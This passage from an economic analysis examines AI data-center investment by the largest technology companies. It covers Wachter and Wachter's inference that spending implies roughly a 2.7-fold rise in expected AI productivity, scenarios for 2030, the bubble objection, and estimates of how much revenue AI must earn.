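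The gap in spending exaggerates how much investors and the planner disagree about what chips are worth. Under GATE's adjustment-cost formula, the last chip costs about 23 times as much when the world spends $25 trillion on chips as when it spends $381 billion. Assuming a chip's value doesn't depend on how many others there are, companies would stop at $381 billion if they valued the last chip at one twenty-third of the planner's valuation.

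Several ordinary obstacles could almost account for that gap. As an illustration, suppose companies can charge for half of the benefits, see an even chance that AI will be worth nothing to them, and lose half of the remaining value to delays. Suppose they also want benefits of twice the cost before making an irreversible investment. Together, these obstacles would cut what they will pay for a chip to one-sixteenth. GATE could then be right about AI's potential and still be useless for predicting investment. Nobody has measured the actual size of these four effects.

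Share prices are little evidence that companies are investing too little. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day in October, after it reported record capital spending and said its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The next day, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of concern about AI spending. Shareholders who thought companies should spend far more would presumably have welcomed Alphabet's record spending. But Alphabet's search business had also slowed and the chip maker Intel had given a poor forecast, so the falls aren't clear evidence of what shareholders thought about AI investment.

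In GATE, early investment brings in nothing. This is clearly wrong, and investors can observe that real companies have earned more from AI as they have expanded. Those earnings may explain why companies keep investing without the foresight of GATE's planner.

### How much AI investment adds to GDP

The five companies' spending was equal to 1.2% of American GDP in 2025 and about 2.5% in 2026, according to the latest figures. The spending has added much less than that to GDP, partly because the United States imports most of the hardware. If a company buys $100 of servers and $70 of their value comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, but GDP rises by only $30.

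In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtract imports from the contribution of information technology investment to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, this reduced the apparent contribution from more than one percentage point of annualized growth to 0.3 points. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They report that the net contribution averaged around 20% of GDP growth, though their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%.

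These figures cover all computers and software, so they probably overstate AI's part. But official statistics may count some AI servers as running costs, or miss profits that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

Some early claims about AI's contribution to growth were so large because they counted demand for imports. For example, the economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in American demand, including demand for imports, in the first half of 2025.

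Carpinelli and colleagues report the contributions as annual rates, so each quarter's figure must be divided by four to get its effect on the level of GDP. Together, the three quarters add a little under 0.3%.

Subtracting imports makes no difference in a model of the whole world, such as GATE, because a server assembled in Mexico for an American data center is still part of world output.

Data centers also add to GDP when they sell computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If companies rented out all their racks at those prices, a year's revenue would at least equal the investment.

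Actual revenue suggests a slower return. The three largest cloud businesses had revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters. If that was 25% more than the year before, revenue grew by $70 billion, compared with the $180 billion their parent companies invested in 2024. Some of that investment replaced old equipment or served the companies' own products. Sales to other businesses also don't add to GDP directly, because they count as a cost of producing something else.

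Most of the growth GATE predicts would come from AI doing work that people do now, and would appear in the statistics as higher output per worker. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues considered it too early to assess such gains reliably.

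## Inferring expected productivity from investment data

GATE starts from assumptions about AI and calculates how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter instead start from what the five largest builders of data centers have spent and are likely to spend, and work out how productive AI must become for those companies to break even. They find that productivity in the AI sector must rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If the companies' managers invest sensibly, they expect roughly this increase.

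### From capital to productivity

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

output = z^(1 − α) × K^α

Here α is one-third. Occasionally a boom multiplies the AI sector's z by a fixed factor, while z in the rest of the economy stays the same.

Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to pay investors and cover depreciation:

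α × (z / K)^(1 − α) = required return + depreciation rate

Wachter and Wachter set the required return on AI capital at 15% and its depreciation at 25%, so the last dollar of capital must earn 40 cents a year. After a boom, the last dollar earns more, and firms expand until it earns 40 cents again. Because the formula depends only on the ratio of productivity (z) to capital (K), firms that become twice as productive want twice as much capital. We can therefore infer productivity growth from capital growth, whether investors require 10% or 15%, as long as the required return stays constant.

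The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If this exactly replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. The calculation then supposes that a boom came before 2024, that firms built all the extra capital they wanted in the first year, and that they only replaced worn-out capital in the next three. If productivity rises by a factor of x, total investment is

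620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × x)

Actual and forecast investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives

x = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The calculation matches total investment but not its timing. In it, firms invest about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, while actual investment started much lower and kept rising. Capital bought later has had less time to wear out, so adding up the same spending year by year gives a larger stock at the end of 2027, about $2.16 trillion, or 3.5 times the starting stock. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending implies a larger boom, but they keep the lower figure.

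The 2.7 figure is also larger than the gain that conventional productivity statistics would show. With the same capital and labor, output in the model rises by only 93%. The rest of the increase comes later, as firms add capital.

### Data, forecasts and assumptions

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in 2022, 2024 and 2025 | $155, $226 and $381 billion | Company accounts |
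| Investment in 2026 | $755 billion | Company forecasts, except for Microsoft, where analysts supplied the figure |
| Investment in 2027 | $1,090 billion | The paper's own estimates |
| Starting capital | $620 billion | Assumption that investment in 2022 only replaced worn-out capital |
| Depreciation and α | 25% and one-third | Assumptions |
| Chance of another boom in 2029 and in 2030 | 50% each | Assumption |
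| Yearly chance of a boom after 2030 | 4% | Share prices, combined with further assumptions |

Forecasts make up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. If investment in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied rise in productivity would be 2.4-fold.

Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Oracle, $105 billion, seems too high. They describe it as an average across two fiscal years, but their figures for those years are about $68 billion and $85 to $95 billion, which average roughly $80 billion. The difference hardly changes the overall result. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting about $1.1 trillion for the largest companies in 2027, and putting its figures into the formula also gives 2.7.

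The starting stock matters more. If only a third of the $155 billion was for AI and other investment stayed constant, the same formula would give a rise of 6.1 times, though for a much smaller sector.

A lower depreciation rate reduces the estimated rise. An average rate of 15%, which allows for longer-lived buildings and power equipment, gives a rise of 2.2 times rather than 2.7. Wachter and Wachter calculate the lower figure but don't adopt it, because they regard the boom as a real event that shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. This reason is weak because the 2.7 figure also depends on a depreciation rate.

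### Three scenarios for 2030

To look beyond 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in each of 2029 and 2030. Each boom would multiply productivity by 2.7. The output figures below are based on their settings. Output before the first boom is about $744 billion.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed odds | AI sector's yearly output | Addition to GDP by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
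| Moderate | None | 25% | $2.0 trillion | 5% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | $5.5 trillion | 20% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | $14.8 trillion | 58% |

AI starts at about 3.1% of GDP, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds a little over 5% to GDP. That starting share depends on the assumed required return and depreciation rate, so the required return affects the GDP figures but not the factor of 2.7.

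These gains come on top of ordinary growth. Even the smallest is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. The model may still understate the effect on GDP, because it leaves out any gains other businesses get from cheaper AI. Jessica Wachter agreed with this criticism in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026).

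The moderate scenario adds about $1.3 trillion a year to output, a small fraction of the $50 trillion in wages that motivates GATE's planner. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would produce about $52 trillion a year, counting it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000. Reaching that would take roughly three more booms. So the companies' spending through 2027 is consistent with a large gain from AI, but it doesn't require them to expect anything close to full automation.

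The moderate scenario would also feel like a bust, because yearly investment would settle at about $441 billion, well under half of the 2027 estimate. Vanguard reports that analysts expect $1.2 trillion in 2030, which is about the level where investment would settle after one further boom.

### Why 50% is a choice

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "nobody knows" whether another boom will come, and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. A yes-or-no event has the largest possible variance when its chance is 50%. But two coin flips imply a 75% chance of at least one more boom, which is a fairly confident prediction. With four flips, one every six months, the chance would be 94%.

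The interviewer, Teddy Downey, suggested 30% as an alternative. The odds of the moderate scenario would then rise from 25% to 49%, and the average addition to GDP would fall from 26% to 16%. At 10% a year, the average would be about 8.5%. The investment data don't show which annual figure is right, because the 2.7 is calculated without using the odds of later booms. Wachter and Wachter cite widely varying forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, but those forecasts don't cover how productive AI companies will be.

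The two-year window is also a choice. Jessica Wachter explained that many industry forecasts run only to the early 2030s. The high odds also have to end at some point, because with a 50% chance every year, productivity would grow by an average of about 85% a year, and an AI company's value would be infinite at a discount rate of 15%.

For later years, the paper subtracts a dividend yield of about 1% from a required return of about 8% on American shares, which gives expected dividend growth of 7%. A 4% chance each year of a boom that raises productivity by 169% would produce this growth. This assumes that dividends from the whole stock market grow at the AI sector's rate, although AI is still a small part of the economy.

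Windfall Trust considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios. That is a reasonable way to use the model, but it conflicts with the paper's combined probability of 75% for those two scenarios.

### Spending in advance of the next boom

The figure of 2.7 rests on the assumption that nobody invested before 2028 in the hope of another boom. Wachter and Wachter call this assumption "admittedly unrealistic", and construction times make it even less realistic.

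If firms had already seen a 50% chance of another boom each year, that expectation alone would have made them want more capital. The same growth in capital would then imply a first boom of only about 1.9 times. We can't tell from investment data alone whether a large gain has already happened or a smaller one has happened alongside an expectation of more. This makes it harder to accept Jessica Wachter's description of the moderate scenario as "already baked in", because some of the investment may pay off only if another boom comes.

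### The bubble objection

The calculation identifies the boom that managers believe has happened, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this doesn't prove it did. If managers were wrong and customers wouldn't pay for more AI, companies would lose money, share prices would fall, and some borrowers might go bankrupt.

The telecom boom shows that the method can fail badly. With steady growth in investment from 1995 to 2000 and 10% depreciation, the same kind of calculation implies that American telecom companies became about 30% more productive, but many of them went bankrupt soon afterward.

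Wachter and Wachter reply that firms may also invest too little, either because their managers are cautious or because they have market power and hold back to keep prices high. In either case, the true gain would be larger than 2.7 times. Jessica Wachter added on The Capitol Forum's call that the largest companies have invested well over the past 20 years, and that the fiber from the 1990s eventually proved useful. Her first point has a selection problem, since these companies are the largest partly because their earlier investments succeeded, and the fiber's later usefulness didn't help the investors who paid for it.

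She also considers it rare but not unprecedented for a large company to become almost three times as productive, though she said she still needed to collect some of the data. It would be more unusual for several of the world's largest companies to do so at once.

A race for customers could also make spending a poor guide to expected productivity. *The AI investment race* estimates spending from 2024 to 2027 at 1.5 times the efficient level. If that is right and spending in 2022 was efficient, the implied rise in expected productivity falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times. With the paper's higher ratio of actual to efficient spending, about three, it falls to 1.2 times.

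To answer this objection, Wachter and Wachter treat each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and apply the formula to its own spending:

| Company | Investment in 2022 | Investment from 2024 to 2027 | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 times |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 times |
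| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 times |

These estimates show that the result doesn't depend on one unusual company, but they don't fully answer the objection. A company that expected to take over the customers of four equal rivals would want five times as much capital even if AI made nobody more productive.

Oracle's 6.1 is the least reliable figure, because the company invested so little in 2022. Oracle is also a difficult case for the assumption that companies can always raise money. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, nearly $130 billion of debt, and $260 billion of lease commitments for projects that hadn't begun.

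Financing conditions could bias the estimate either way. If lenders limit what a company can spend, it invests less than its beliefs justify, and the method underestimates the productivity it expects. But if lenders or a government would bear much of the loss, shareholders may support an investment that is unlikely to pay off, and the method could overestimate expected productivity. Jessica Wachter confirmed on the call that the model leaves out bailouts.

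### How much revenue AI needs

Several analysts have asked how much AI must earn to pay for its data centers, without assuming that it will. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives the basic condition:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capital spending / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital

The simplest version comes from investor David Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). He doubles the about $750 billion of data center spending in 2026 to allow for a 50% margin, so AI customers would have to pay $1.5 trillion over the lifetime of that year's investment. The true requirement is higher because his calculation includes no return for investors.

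Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's model, described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), covers nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032. To earn a 10% return, that capacity would need revenue of $3.55 trillion a year once it is fully operating. The result depends heavily on how long equipment lasts. At a 10% return, $1 of equipment has to earn 23 cents a year if it lasts six years, or 40 cents a year if it lasts three. With three-year equipment, the required revenue rises to $5.7 trillion a year.

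The consulting firm Bain estimates that the AI industry will need $6 trillion in yearly revenue by 2031, when yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the figure for 2030 at $2 trillion. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reports that this earlier estimate assumed $500 billion of yearly investment. Both estimates therefore require $4 of revenue for each $1 of investment, and the required revenue tripled because projected investment tripled.

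Wachter and Wachter's scenarios imply a similar ratio:

| Calculation | Yearly investment | Yearly revenue or output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, United States | $1.1 trillion on average | $3.55 trillion | 3.2 |
| Bain, 2025 | $0.5 trillion | $2 trillion | 4 |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion | 4 |
| Moderate scenario | $0.44 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 4.6 |
| Transformative scenario | $1.2 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 4.6 |

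The comparison is rough, because revenue includes the cost of supplies and output doesn't. Still, the calculations mostly give similar figures for how much AI must earn per dollar invested. They differ mainly in the amount of investment expected.

Wachter and Wachter treat the revenue requirement as evidence of what companies expect, while other analysts compare it with their own revenue forecasts and find a shortfall. The research firm Gartner calculates that data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 and expects at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Bain thinks existing uses could supply only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion (Open Magazine, 2026, *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*).

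The extra $1.3 trillion of output in the moderate scenario falls within Bain's range for existing uses. Spending through 2027 might therefore pay off without any new kind of AI product, but spending at the rate Bain projects for 2031 would pay off only with new kinds of products.

Shipp and Beale (2026), in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, are less reassuring about the three largest cloud businesses. Analysts expect their revenue to grow by about 34% a year from 2025 to 2030, reaching 4.3 times its 2025 level and giving a return on capital of 17%. At 22% a year, revenue would still reach 2.7 times its 2025 level, but the return would fall to 8.7%. This is well below the 15% that Wachter and Wachter assume investors require, partly because the cloud businesses in this scenario keep investing heavily after 2027.
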